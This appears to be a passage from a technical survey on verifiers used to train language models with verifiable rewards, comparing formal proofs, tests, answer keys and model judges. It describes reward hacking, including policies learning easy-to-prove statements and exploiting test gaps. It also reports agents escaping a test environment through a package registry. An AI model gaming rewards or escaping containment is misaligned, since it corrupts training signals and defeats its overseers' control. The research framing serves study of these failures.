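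In an evaluation, the same mistakes matter much more. A score should show how many of the original problems a system can solve, so a proof of a different statement should not count. If 5 of 100 problems have contradictory assumptions, a system could gain five points without solving any of them. Experts translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems by hand for AlphaProof, which solved three of the six.

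A mistranslation can also produce a wrong reward in training if the goal is to answer the original question. In Chen and colleagues' automatic formalization of answers, for example, about 15% of the accepted answers were wrong. Even so, Gupta and Joshi report that a model trained this way averaged 35.40% on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56% for one trained with the correct answers. The errors may have done so little harm because the policy had no easy way to cause them. A policy that wrote the formal statements itself and earned a reward for every proof could learn to write statements that are easy to prove.

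## Why a shared training method does not make verification one problem

AlphaProof learns from a proof assistant's kernel, and other models learn from tests or answer keys, but in each case the training algorithm receives only a number. These verifiers' verdicts mean different things, and fixing one verifier's errors often does nothing for another's, so verification is not one problem that researchers could solve once for every domain. Training practice, logic and the way AI agents work do give some support to treating it as one.

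### The case for one problem

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines RLVR with a single formula. A function called "verify" compares an output with a reference, and training raises the function's average value while keeping the model close to its original version. The function can stand for a computer algebra system, a test suite, a proof assistant, a database lookup or the result of a game. According to the guide, this can fail only if a model finds outputs that pass without being correct, which is reward hacking.

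Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, go further and write that RLVR effectively eliminates the risk of reward hacking because a model "cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker". But a compiler accepts many programs that compute the wrong thing, and a few lines later the survey also warns that a policy will exploit any gaps in a test suite. Gupta and Joshi cite the claim about reward hacking and note that the survey did not measure how often verifiers err.

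Chojecki proves that, under certain assumptions, a collection of mathematics and coding tasks can reproduce the results of any benchmark as closely as one likes. Coding tasks alone are enough, because a scoring program can check for one particular output, and a combination of such programs can give each of many outputs the same score as the benchmark being reproduced. Formal proofs alone are not enough, because a kernel rejects nearly every text that isn't a proof and so cannot give those texts different scores. Chojecki suggests that compact coding datasets could eventually replace much of the broader data that developers train on.

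His theorem shows that a suitable scoring program exists, but someone has to know the scores to write it. For example, the program could reproduce experts' grades for 1,000 written proofs by storing the grades in a table, but the experts would still have to read the proofs to grade them.

The Curry–Howard correspondence also links formal mathematics with program proofs. Lean uses it to treat a proof as a program whose type is the statement, so checking a proof and checking a program's type are the same operation. But most types specify little of what a program does. For example, a function that doubles a number can have the same type as one that always returns 0. Type checking proves a program correct only if the type includes the full specification. The correspondence also does not extend to answer keys, ordinary tests or proofs in prose.

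Kang and Kim (2026) make the most careful argument for treating verification as one problem in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*. They describe AI programming and AI theorem proving as the same loop, in which a statistical model proposes candidates and a deductive check accepts or rejects each one. For a program, the check runs it on one input for a limited number of steps and compares the result with the expected one. For a proof, it checks every step. Both checks are finite calculations, so their results don't depend on how the model found the candidate.

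### What each verdict certifies

Even systems with a single training loop use several verifiers. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes a "unified verification framework" that uses exact matching for fixed answers, trained reward models for free-form answers and a sandbox for code. The rewards also differ in meaning. In mathematics, the reward model estimates whether an answer is equivalent to the reference. For search tasks, its scores predict which of two responses people would prefer, so a score is meaningful only relative to another.

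The table compares the five main kinds of verification.

| | Answer checking | Grading written proofs | Testing programs | Proving programs | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a pass certifies | The extracted answer matches the key | The grader found no serious error | The program behaved as required on the tested inputs | The modeled program meets its specification on all allowed inputs | The formal statement follows from the axioms |
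| Who supplies the reference | The question's author or a model | The author of a rubric, or the grader | The project's developers or a model | A programmer or a model | Whoever formalizes the statement |
| Usual direction of error | Rejects correct answers | Depends on the judge, but many accept flawed proofs | Accepts wrong programs | Rejects correct programs when it finds no proof | Rejects valid proofs that exceed a time limit |
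| Trusted base | The key and the matching code | The judge and its instructions | The tests and the environment | The verifier, compiler, hardware and assumptions | The kernel, axioms, definitions and statement |
| Cost | Very low | A model call or an expert's time for each reading | A run for each test, plus a secure environment | High for people, but often minutes for a model on a small program | Low for checking a short proof, often high for writing one |
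| What more computation can fix | Some missed matches | One-off slips | Errors on some untested inputs | Proofs the solver missed | Missing proofs and bugs in a single kernel |

The directions of error are only tendencies. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction depends less on the type of verifier than on what it checks and who built it. For example, one reward model for mathematics accepted only 2.0% of artificially corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Tests written by language models also tend to reject correct programs, unlike most tests written by people.

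### One case and every case

One counterexample proves that a program is wrong, but no list of examples can prove that the sum of the first n odd numbers is n² for every n.

Kang and Kim express the difference with a check R(a, w) that a computer can always complete, where a is a problem and w is a candidate:

there is some w for which R(a, w) holds

for every w, R(a, w) holds

Logicians call a statement of the first form Σ₁ and one of the second form Π₁. A single w that passes the check proves a Σ₁ statement. For a Π₁ statement, each successful check covers only one w, so the checks prove the statement only if they are known to cover every w.

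"This theorem has a proof" is a Σ₁ statement, even if the theorem is about every natural number. Here w is the proof and R checks it, so one finite text can settle a claim about infinitely many numbers. Comparing two whole numbers is also a finite check, although Richardson's theorem rules out a complete procedure for comparing more general expressions. Proofs written in ordinary prose don't fit this scheme, because nobody has defined precisely which ones are acceptable. A judge can always return a verdict on such a proof, but no fixed R determines whether the verdict is right.

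Searching for a proof is much harder than checking one. Suppose an AI system tries a limited number of candidate proofs for each statement and answers "no proof" if they all fail. Kang and Kim show that it will give this answer for infinitely many statements that do have proofs. If there were only finitely many such mistakes, a table of corrections could fix them, and the system would then correctly decide whether any statement has a proof. Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no program can do this. A better model finds more proofs within the limit, but some of its "no proof" answers will still be wrong.

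The same argument applies, under mild assumptions, to a system that searches for an input that breaks a program. Missing such an input can do more harm than missing a proof, because a company that finds no bug may go on to use a dangerous program, while a mathematician has only wasted the effort of searching.

Real computers have limited memory, so in principle one could test every case. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion inputs, and a computer that tests a billion per second could try them all in about four seconds. If the expected answers are right, passing all those tests amounts to a proof. A function of two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs of inputs, which would take the same computer about 10²² years. A proof with an invariant covers all the pairs without checking each one. Undecidability means only that no single method works for all programs, so it does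 not prevent such a proof for a particular program.

Kang and Kim identify four risks that remain after a program has been proved safe. The verifier could be unsound, the axioms could contradict each other, the definitions could fail to express what people meant, or the real system could do something that the mathematical model leaves out. If the axioms are consistent, they cannot prove a false claim that a program never misbehaves. If they did, someone could calculate a counterexample, and that calculation would prove the claim false, so the axioms would contradict each other.

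A program proof may not match the real system it describes, a risk that pure mathematics doesn't have even if the same kernel checks both. Kang and Kim give the example of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment through its package registry. The registry had been tested as a way to download packages, but the agents could also use it to send requests to other servers. A proof about the environment as its developers understood it would have been valid, but the agents could still have escaped.

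### Remedies that do not carry over

An up-to-date copy of the kernel nanoda would have rejected the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. But every sound kernel should accept the proof of FormalMath's faulty divisor problem, so running more kernels would not reveal the mistake. Reviewing the problem's statement would reveal it, but a similar review would have missed the Collatz error, which was in the proof rather than the statement.

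More tests give stronger statistical evidence about a program. If a program fails on a share p of inputs, it passes N randomly chosen tests with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about 5% when p = 3/N. Passing 10,000 random tests therefore gives 95% confidence that a program fails on less than 0.03% of such inputs. Doubling the number of tests halves this limit but never brings it to zero. The calculation is also of little use for inputs that an attacker chooses, such as the 156-byte archive that crashed lean-zip.

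Looser answer matching accepts correct answers in unexpected formats, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning behind them is valid. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures this gap for explanations of decisions made under rules written as computer code, which let the researchers check whether an explanation gave the real reason for a decision. A verifier that checked only the decision chose the wrong explanation 50.4% of the time, no better than a coin toss. The results cover only one kind of task, but such a verifier gives the same reward to any two explanations that lead to the same decision.

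Even a better judge can be applying a bad rubric. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained models to answer medical questions. With a weak judge, the share of new rubric credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge avoided this trend, and the trained model got better at satisfying the rubric, but other judges who did not use the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

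### What does carry over

The formula for the share of accepted outputs that are correct works for any verifier with known error rates, as does the distinction between random errors and those a policy can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi use these ideas to propose one reporting standard for all domains. Researchers would report the verifier's exact version and settings, and measure both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They would also attack model-based verifiers and repeat experiments with more than one family of models. The repetition matters because 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model.

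Developers also isolate different verifiers in similar ways. Whether they run tests in a fresh container or check a proof with comparator, they control what passes from the untrusted system to the verifier. This works less well for LLM judges, which have to read the untrusted text itself.

All these verifiers can also give a policy too little to learn from. Srivastava and Aggarwal point out that a yes-or-no reward gives a correct proof with one typo the same score as complete nonsense. They call for partial credit that a program can check, but each domain needs its own version. In programming, the share of tests passed is easy to calculate, but a proof with 19 good steps out of 20 may contain no useful part of the argument.

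### Whether training in one domain helps another

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, tested whether training with one verifier improves a model in every domain, as one might expect if verification were one problem. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from one of four domains, then tested it on all four. The table shows how many percentage points it gained during training.

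| Trained on | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but only logic problems improved its logic much. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a lot of mathematics, so almost any of this training could bring out its mathematical skills. The science results are harder to interpret because the model started at only 8% to 11% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options should score 25%. It probably often failed to give a usable answer, so some of its gain may come from learning the required format.

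The order of training mattered too. A model trained on science scored 38.3% on the science test, but 25.4% after further training on mathematics. A model trained on mathematics first and then science scored 40.8%.

Studies disagree on whether training only on mathematics improves coding. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) found that it did, while *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that it hurt coding but helped with puzzles. The studies used different models, and those in *AceReason-Nemotron* had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Answer extraction may also distort such comparisons. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, a base model trained on code sometimes answered other kinds of questions in a format that the checker couldn't read, so some of its apparent loss of skill may have been correct answers marked wrong.

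Answer formatting can also make transfer look larger than it is. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, the MATH-500 score of a model trained to find counterexamples rose from 13% to 65%. The score had already reached 55% after the imitation stage, which taught the model to present answers in the expected form, so reinforcement learning added only about 10 points.

A model may not need a verifier to improve at mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that training on chat prompts with a learned reward model produced nearly the same gains in mathematics and code as RLVR on mathematics. However, training with a verifier improved open-ended answers only up to a point. A higher mathematics score is therefore weak evidence that the verifier used in training was good.

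Another question is whether a model that learns to judge work in one domain can judge it in another. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, trained small models to pick a correct solution from several candidates. Without this training, the small model's picks averaged 37.9% accuracy on three mathematics competitions. Training on mathematics raised this to 51.8%, and training on code raised it to 42.6%. On a coding benchmark, each kind of training raised accuracy by only about two points.

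Toshniwal and colleagues attribute the weaker results from code partly to noisy, incomplete tests and partly to the difficulty of comparing programs. Their experiment does not separate the two explanations, but training on the same programs with stronger tests would help.

Formal proofs can also help train graders of written ones. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had a model write proofs in which every sentence was paired with a matching Lean step. Lean checked the steps, and everything from the first failure onward was labeled "incorrect". A second model removed cases it classified as errors in the Lean code alone. This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labeled steps, without human annotation.

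Lean's soundness did not make the negative labels reliable, because a Lean step can fail even when the mathematics is right. Claude Opus 5 reviewed a sample and found no error in 20 of 47 proofs labeled incorrect. The team then removed the types of failure most often caused by the Lean code, but in the two largest remaining categories, the reviewer still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound.

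The labels were still useful. A small Qwen model trained on them labeled every step correctly in 74.7% of test proofs, compared with 48.2% before training and 60.3% when trained on human labels from PRM800K instead. Its balanced accuracy on olympiad proofs graded by people rose from 53.8% to 66.4%, where random guessing would score 50%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85.4% without special training.

The team also trained a copy of the model to solve problems instead of judging proofs. Its accuracy on final answers rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its ability to check proofs barely changed. It labeled every step correctly in 48.3% of test proofs, almost the same as before.

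### Combining verifiers

Verifiers miss different errors, so developers can require an output to pass several of them. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called HOA that does this. One AI agent, the worker, writes a solution, and another, the reviewer, compares it with the original problem. The reviewer can't edit the solution or see the worker's conversation history, which makes it less likely to adopt the worker's assumptions. For mathematics, a tool called comparator must also confirm that the Lean proof establishes a trusted statement. If either check fails, the worker gets the objections and tries again.

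The reviewer looks for missing cases and misread questions, while comparator catches invalid steps and forbidden axioms. In programming tasks, the agents write and run their own tests instead. HOA with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 600 out of 600 on the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics problems, graded by hidden tests. The same model without the HOA workflow scored 562.

On Lean-Eval, Lean's public leaderboard, HOA solved 251 of 304 problems, while the model alone had an official result of 112. More computing time explains only part of such gains. When both systems had 150 hours on a set of 100 problems, HOA solved 63, while the model alone solved 34 and made no progress after about 30 hours. HOA also had a library of previously proved lemmas, and its developers did not isolate the effect of each component, so the reviewer's contribution is unclear.

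These scores are also weak evidence of how well the reviewer detects a wrong formal statement, because Lean-Eval supplies the statements and comparator decides whether a proof counts. The reviewer has a harder job in physics, where HOA itself translates the problem into Lean. There, the reviewer must reject translations that leave out a physical law, omit a value from a figure or assume the answer. The worker can't change a statement once the reviewer approves it.

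Comparator can't make up for a mistake in that review. Suppose 10% of the translations are wrong, and the reviewer approves all the correct ones and a fifth of the wrong ones. About 2.2% of the approved statements will then be wrong. If wrong statements are as easy to prove as correct ones, about 2.2% of the final proofs will be of the wrong statement, no matter how many kernels check them. The share would be higher if the wrong statements were easier to prove. HOA's developers have not fully measured how often the reviewer wrongly accepts a solution.

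Chen and colleagues' automatic system divides the work similarly. Its consistency checker compares each question and answer with the Lean translation in both directions, but the system still accepted some wrong answers.

Using a weak verifier to weight answers can work better than requiring every verifier to accept them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a model learned from the most common answer among its own samples. The researchers added a verifier so weak that only 25% to 39% of the answers it accepted were correct. Results improved for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark when they used it to give some votes more weight, but got worse when they used it to discard answers.
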